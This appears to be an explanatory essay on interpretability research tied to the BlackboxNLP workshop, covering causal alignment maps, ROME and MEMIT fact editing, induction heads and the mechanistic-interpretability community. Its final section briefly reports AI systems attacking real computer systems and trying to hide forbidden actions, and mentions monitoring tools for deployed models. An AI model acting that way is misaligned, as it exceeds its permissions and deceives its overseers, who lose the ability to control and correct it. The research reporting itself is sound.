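In the copying network, no single neuron holds the partial sum, but the researcher can describe L3 and L2 by their sum and difference instead. For [1, 3, 5], the sum is 4 and the difference is −2. Replacing the sum with 9 and keeping the difference gives L3 = 3.5 and L2 = 5.5, and the network outputs 3.5 + 5.5 + 5 = 14. Every other swap works too, so the interchange intervention accuracy rises from 25% to 100% without any change to the network. The output depends on that sum, although the network never computes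 it as a separate step.

### The objection to unrestricted maps

This alignment map was linear, meaning it used only weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it.

The argument relies mainly on two of its assumptions. First, different inputs produce different hidden states, so the hidden state identifies the input. Second, for every possible output, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it. A complicated enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, even though the researcher credits the network. It can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select a hidden state that makes the network give that output.

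Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen. One task uses sentences like *Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to*, where the right continuation is *Juana*. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They trained non-linear maps on Pythia models and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models' parameters were random. Fully trained models that were too small to learn the task also matched the algorithm, though less well.

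The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. In one of their tests, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50%, probably because they were too small. But the random models still reached 100% on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set isn't enough protection. Harder tests, using kinds of sentence that weren't in the map's training data, would be more convincing.

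Restricting the maps to linear ones is a better defence. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training, and its score rose roughly as the model learned the task, so the restricted method could distinguish a trained network from a random one. However, its conclusions depend on the network encoding the relevant information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A high score means little without the score that the same kind of map gets on an untrained network.

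### David Bau's keynote on editing models

Bau asked whether researchers understand large networks well enough to reprogram them by changing their parameters directly. According to his BlackboxNLP abstract, the talk covered image generators as well as language models and presented causal mediation analysis as a key to finding where to make those changes.

The main language example was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues. ROME begins with causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads *The Eiffel Tower is in the city of* and the researcher saves all its hidden states. In the second, the researcher adds noise to the words *The Eiffel Tower*, and the probability of *Paris* falls. The third repeats the second but restores one hidden state from the first. Suppose the probability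 of *Paris* is 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The total effect is then 0.8, and the indirect effect through the restored state is 0.4. Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had a decisive effect while the model was processing the subject's name.

ROME then edits one of those layers. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that receives a list of numbers $k$ for the subject and returns another list, $Wk$, with information about it. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the researcher first finds an output $v$ that leads to *Rome*, then changes the matrix so that it returns $v$ for $k$. In simplified form, the new matrix is

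$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For another input $q$, the edit changes the output by $(v - Wk)$ times $(k \cdot q)/(k \cdot k)$. If $k$ is $(1, 0)$ and $q$ is $(0, 1)$, the output stays the same. If $q$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the output changes by 60% as much as it does for $k$. The full method also uses statistics about the layer's usual inputs to limit unwanted changes like this.

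The formula helps explain the trade-off between specificity and generalization that Bau discussed. An edit should carry over to other wordings of the same fact, which requires some overlap with $k$, but it shouldn't make the model place other landmarks in Rome. Researchers can combine three measures into an editing score, which is the harmonic mean of efficacy (whether the edited prompt works), generalization (whether paraphrases work) and specificity (whether other facts stay the same). An edit that scores 100%, 100% and 25% gets 50%, while the ordinary average would be 75%, so a method can't make up for widespread damage with perfect results on the edited fact.

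Side effects also build up over repeated edits. According to the forum post *But is it really in Rome*, the model's performance degraded after about ten ROME edits. MEMIT, the follow-up that Bau also presented, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to insert thousands of facts into GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

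The success of these edits does not prove that causal tracing found where the model stores its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in a different place from the one tracing identifies, according to *Locating and Editing Knowledge*, a set of reading notes. A substantial fraction of factual knowledge also lies outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. The two places can differ because tracing finds where restoring information brings back the old answer, while an edit only has to produce a new answer, and a later layer can do that by overriding an earlier one. ROME can therefore be a useful editing tool even if tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

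Recent work also suggests that facts have no single location. Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning differs from replacing one fact with another, so this isn't direct evidence against ROME or MEMIT. But it means that an edited model that answers *Rome* may still contain the information that the tower is in Paris, and the usual editing score wouldn't detect it.

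## Mechanistic interpretability at the workshop and its later influence on NLP research

Catherine Olsson's keynote was the part of the 2022 workshop that dealt most directly with mechanistic interpretability. In its narrow technical sense, the term means explaining a network through the internal causal steps that produce its output. Olsson presented *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which had been published in March. The paper is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones without changing its parameters.

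### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text: after A B ... A, it makes B more likely. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions *Mrs Dursley* and later has *Mrs* again, and there the two heads work as follows:

1. The earlier head copies information about each word to the position after it. The hidden state at *Dursley* now records that the previous word was *Mrs*.
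2. When the model reaches *Mrs* again, the induction head looks for a position that records *Mrs* as the previous word, and finds *Dursley*.
3. The induction head copies *Dursley* to the current position, which raises its score as the next word.

This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore used a repeated sequence of random tokens to identify induction heads. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that following token's score. They suspected that in large models the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the current ones.

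They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction gets as a text goes on. A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. The in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

(The paper's formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, but in this order more learning gives a higher score.) A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5.

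In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped early in training. It was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there, regardless of model size. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Single-layer models had neither the jump nor the heads, as expected if an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. After the jump, models were much better at finishing the name in a repeated *The Dursleys*, but worse at the first *Mrs Potter*, because they now tended to predict *Dursley*.

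### Causal and correlational evidence

Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each position. They let every head blend each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

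The model learns the value of $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. A single head can now identify what came before a word without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

The best evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small models with attention layers only, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The researchers had no such tests for their full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

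| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning depended heavily on timing, which the researchers could check at only 15 points in training. They also pointed out that the jump could occur when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make other mechanisms possible at the same time. A flat score also doesn't mean that nothing changes afterwards. If $L_{50}$ falls from 3.5 to 2.5 while $L_{500}$ falls from 3.1 to 2.1, the score is 0.4 both times, although the model has improved a lot, possibly through new mechanisms. Olsson therefore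 described the evidence as "preliminary and indirect" in the workshop abstract.

### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more specifically to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is also called few-shot learning. For instance, a model given *hot: cold, tall: short, big:* should answer *small*. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on both kinds of in-context learning.

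They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd, Bau and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. Function-vector heads output a compact summary of the task, and adding that summary to a model's hidden state can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Researchers find these heads with causal mediation analysis. They shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer show the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this raises the probability of the correct answer, *small*, from 0.1 to 0.3, the head scores 0.2 on that prompt.

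Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Because some heads score high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. But induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as models grew.

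The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads on few-shot tasks, because the researchers chose them by their effect on such tasks and chose induction heads by where they attend. To limit this bias, they selected the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others. The test also reveals little about heads that do both jobs, because the researchers deliberately left those intact.

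Induction heads may also matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. They left a good test of this, suppressing induction heads during training, to future work.

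Other experiments found a larger role for induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed all the induction heads from models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Continuing an artificial sequence is closer to what defines an induction head than finding the opposite of *big*, so this result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

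How a model is built also affects how much it relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two variants. One variant began training with a few layers and grew by copying blocks of them, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. Removing the heads that ranked highest for induction hurt both variants more than the ordinary model, both on few-shot tasks and on predicting later tokens. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that had formed early and were then copied along with their layers, which may help explain why it relied on them so much.

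Olsson's hypothesis has therefore held up fairly well on the measure she and her colleagues used, but induction heads are probably not the main mechanism for few-shot learning in ordinary models of a few billion parameters. These tests only covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the largest current models.

### Reading weights as words

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, one of the workshop's extended abstracts, Guy Dar, Mor Geva, Ankit Gupta and Jonathan Berant interpret a model's weights by projecting them onto the vocabulary, without running the model.

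The idea builds on the last step of a language model, which scores each word by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that word's weights. Every neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. A researcher can take the dot product of that list directly with each word's weights to see which scores the neuron raises or lowers. Suppose the neuron adds $(2, -1)$, and the weights are $(1, 0)$ for *Paris*, $(0.5, 0.5)$ for *Rome* and $(-1, 1)$ for *banana*. The products are 2, 0.5 and −3, so the neuron raises the score of *Paris* the most and lowers the score of *banana*.

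For an attention head, the projection gives a score for each pair of words:

$$e_a^\top M\, w_b$$

Here $e_a$ is the list of numbers that represents word $a$ when the model reads it, $w_b$ is the list of weights for word $b$, and $M$ is the matrix that turns what the head reads at one position into what it adds at another. If the scores are highest when $a$ and $b$ are the same word, the head copies, which is half of the definition of an induction head. Because the scores are expressed in terms of words rather than one model's own coordinates, researchers can also use them to compare different models with the same vocabulary.

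The projection ignores later layers, which may transform or cancel the output of a weight in the middle of the network before it reaches the final scoring step. The method is also less reliable in early layers, where hidden states may not yet be in a form that the final word weights can decode. A list of favoured words doesn't show when a neuron is active or whether the model's answer depends on it, so a researcher still needs an intervention to check. Critics have raised a similar objection to the logit lens, a popular tool that applies the final word weights to hidden states in the middle of a model.

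### What "mechanistic" means

The term "mechanistic interpretability" barely appears in the workshop's programme. None of the 50 archival papers and extended abstracts has "mechanistic" or "circuit" in its title. The term does appear in the BlackboxNLP proceedings, in the biography printed with Olsson's abstract, where it describes her paper.

Titles are a poor test, however, because people use the word in several ways. Two of the 2022 organizers, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four. The examples from the workshop show how much depends on which one a reader has in mind:

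| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Example from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside a network | De Cao and colleagues' search for agreement neurons |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Klubička and Kelleher's probes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the mechanistic interpretability community | Olsson's keynote |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Kunz and colleagues' ratings of written explanations |

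The workshop included mechanistic research in the narrow technical sense, though most of it didn't use the label. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude induction heads, which explain only part of the path.

### Two communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision, and it first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image models. Such models were usually explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for the output. Olah wanted to distinguish this from the study of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out some behaviour. This was a new direction in vision, but NLP researchers had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016,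 using probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons. When members of Olah's group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they continued a line of work that already had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP.

Many who joined them came from outside NLP. They often joined because they worried about existential risk from AI and hoped that understanding models better would reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers didn't know that this community was growing.

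One result was confusion about who had invented what. Activation patching is a general name for swaps like those in interchange interventions. In a popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed the technique to the 2022 ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and another, which appeared at BlackboxNLP, by Geiger and colleagues. Other NLP researchers complained in public. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, another of the 2022 organizers, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work.

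In his guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", citing its culture, research taste and ideas about what counts as good evidence rather than its methods. This distinction is difficult to test, and some of the guide's categories were odd. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which uses activation patching.

The research itself offers better support for Nanda's view. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but as Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge, the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Anthropic's researchers also had an unusually ambitious aim, which they compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, but they credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity,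 and readers can use publication dates to check their claims about who came first.

### The workshop after 2022

BlackboxNLP 2023 included a panel on mechanistic interpretability, and its organizers invited researchers from that community to discuss the divide between it and NLP research. Nanda conceded that these researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialist NLP venues. One obstacle had been the preprint rules at the main NLP conferences, which the Association for Computational Linguistics has since relaxed.

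The vocabulary had reached the workshop's own programme by 2025, when teams in its shared task competed to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. The term "circuit" came from Olah's group in the mechanistic community. The search for causal variables, which Geiger and colleagues pursue with interchange interventions, had roots at BlackboxNLP.

The website for the ninth BlackboxNLP, listed for 29 October 2026 in Budapest, opens with almost the same four questions as in 2022. The workshop has taken up mechanistic topics without changing its basic aims.

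It is hard to tell how much of the later influence was on the research itself rather than on what researchers called it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers had practical reasons to adopt the label "mechanistic", because it attracted students and because charities had given millions of dollars in grants for such work. An increase in papers with that label would therefore be weak evidence that methods had changed. The 2025 shared task is better evidence, because participants had to work on circuits and causal variables whatever they called their research.

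### The retreat from full reverse engineering

Two leading teams have since moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from this goal to working directly on problems in AI safety.

Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Its main long-term goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It is also trying to describe what models do at other levels of detail.

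Urgency explains much of the change in priorities. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate real misbehaviour, including AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. A team might put aside a feasible long-term project for reasons like these, so the change doesn't prove that full reverse engineering is impossible. Cammarata is much more optimistic about studying networks through their own neurons and circuits, and thinks researchers gave up on this too early because they misread the original evidence for superposition.

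However, Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring of deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
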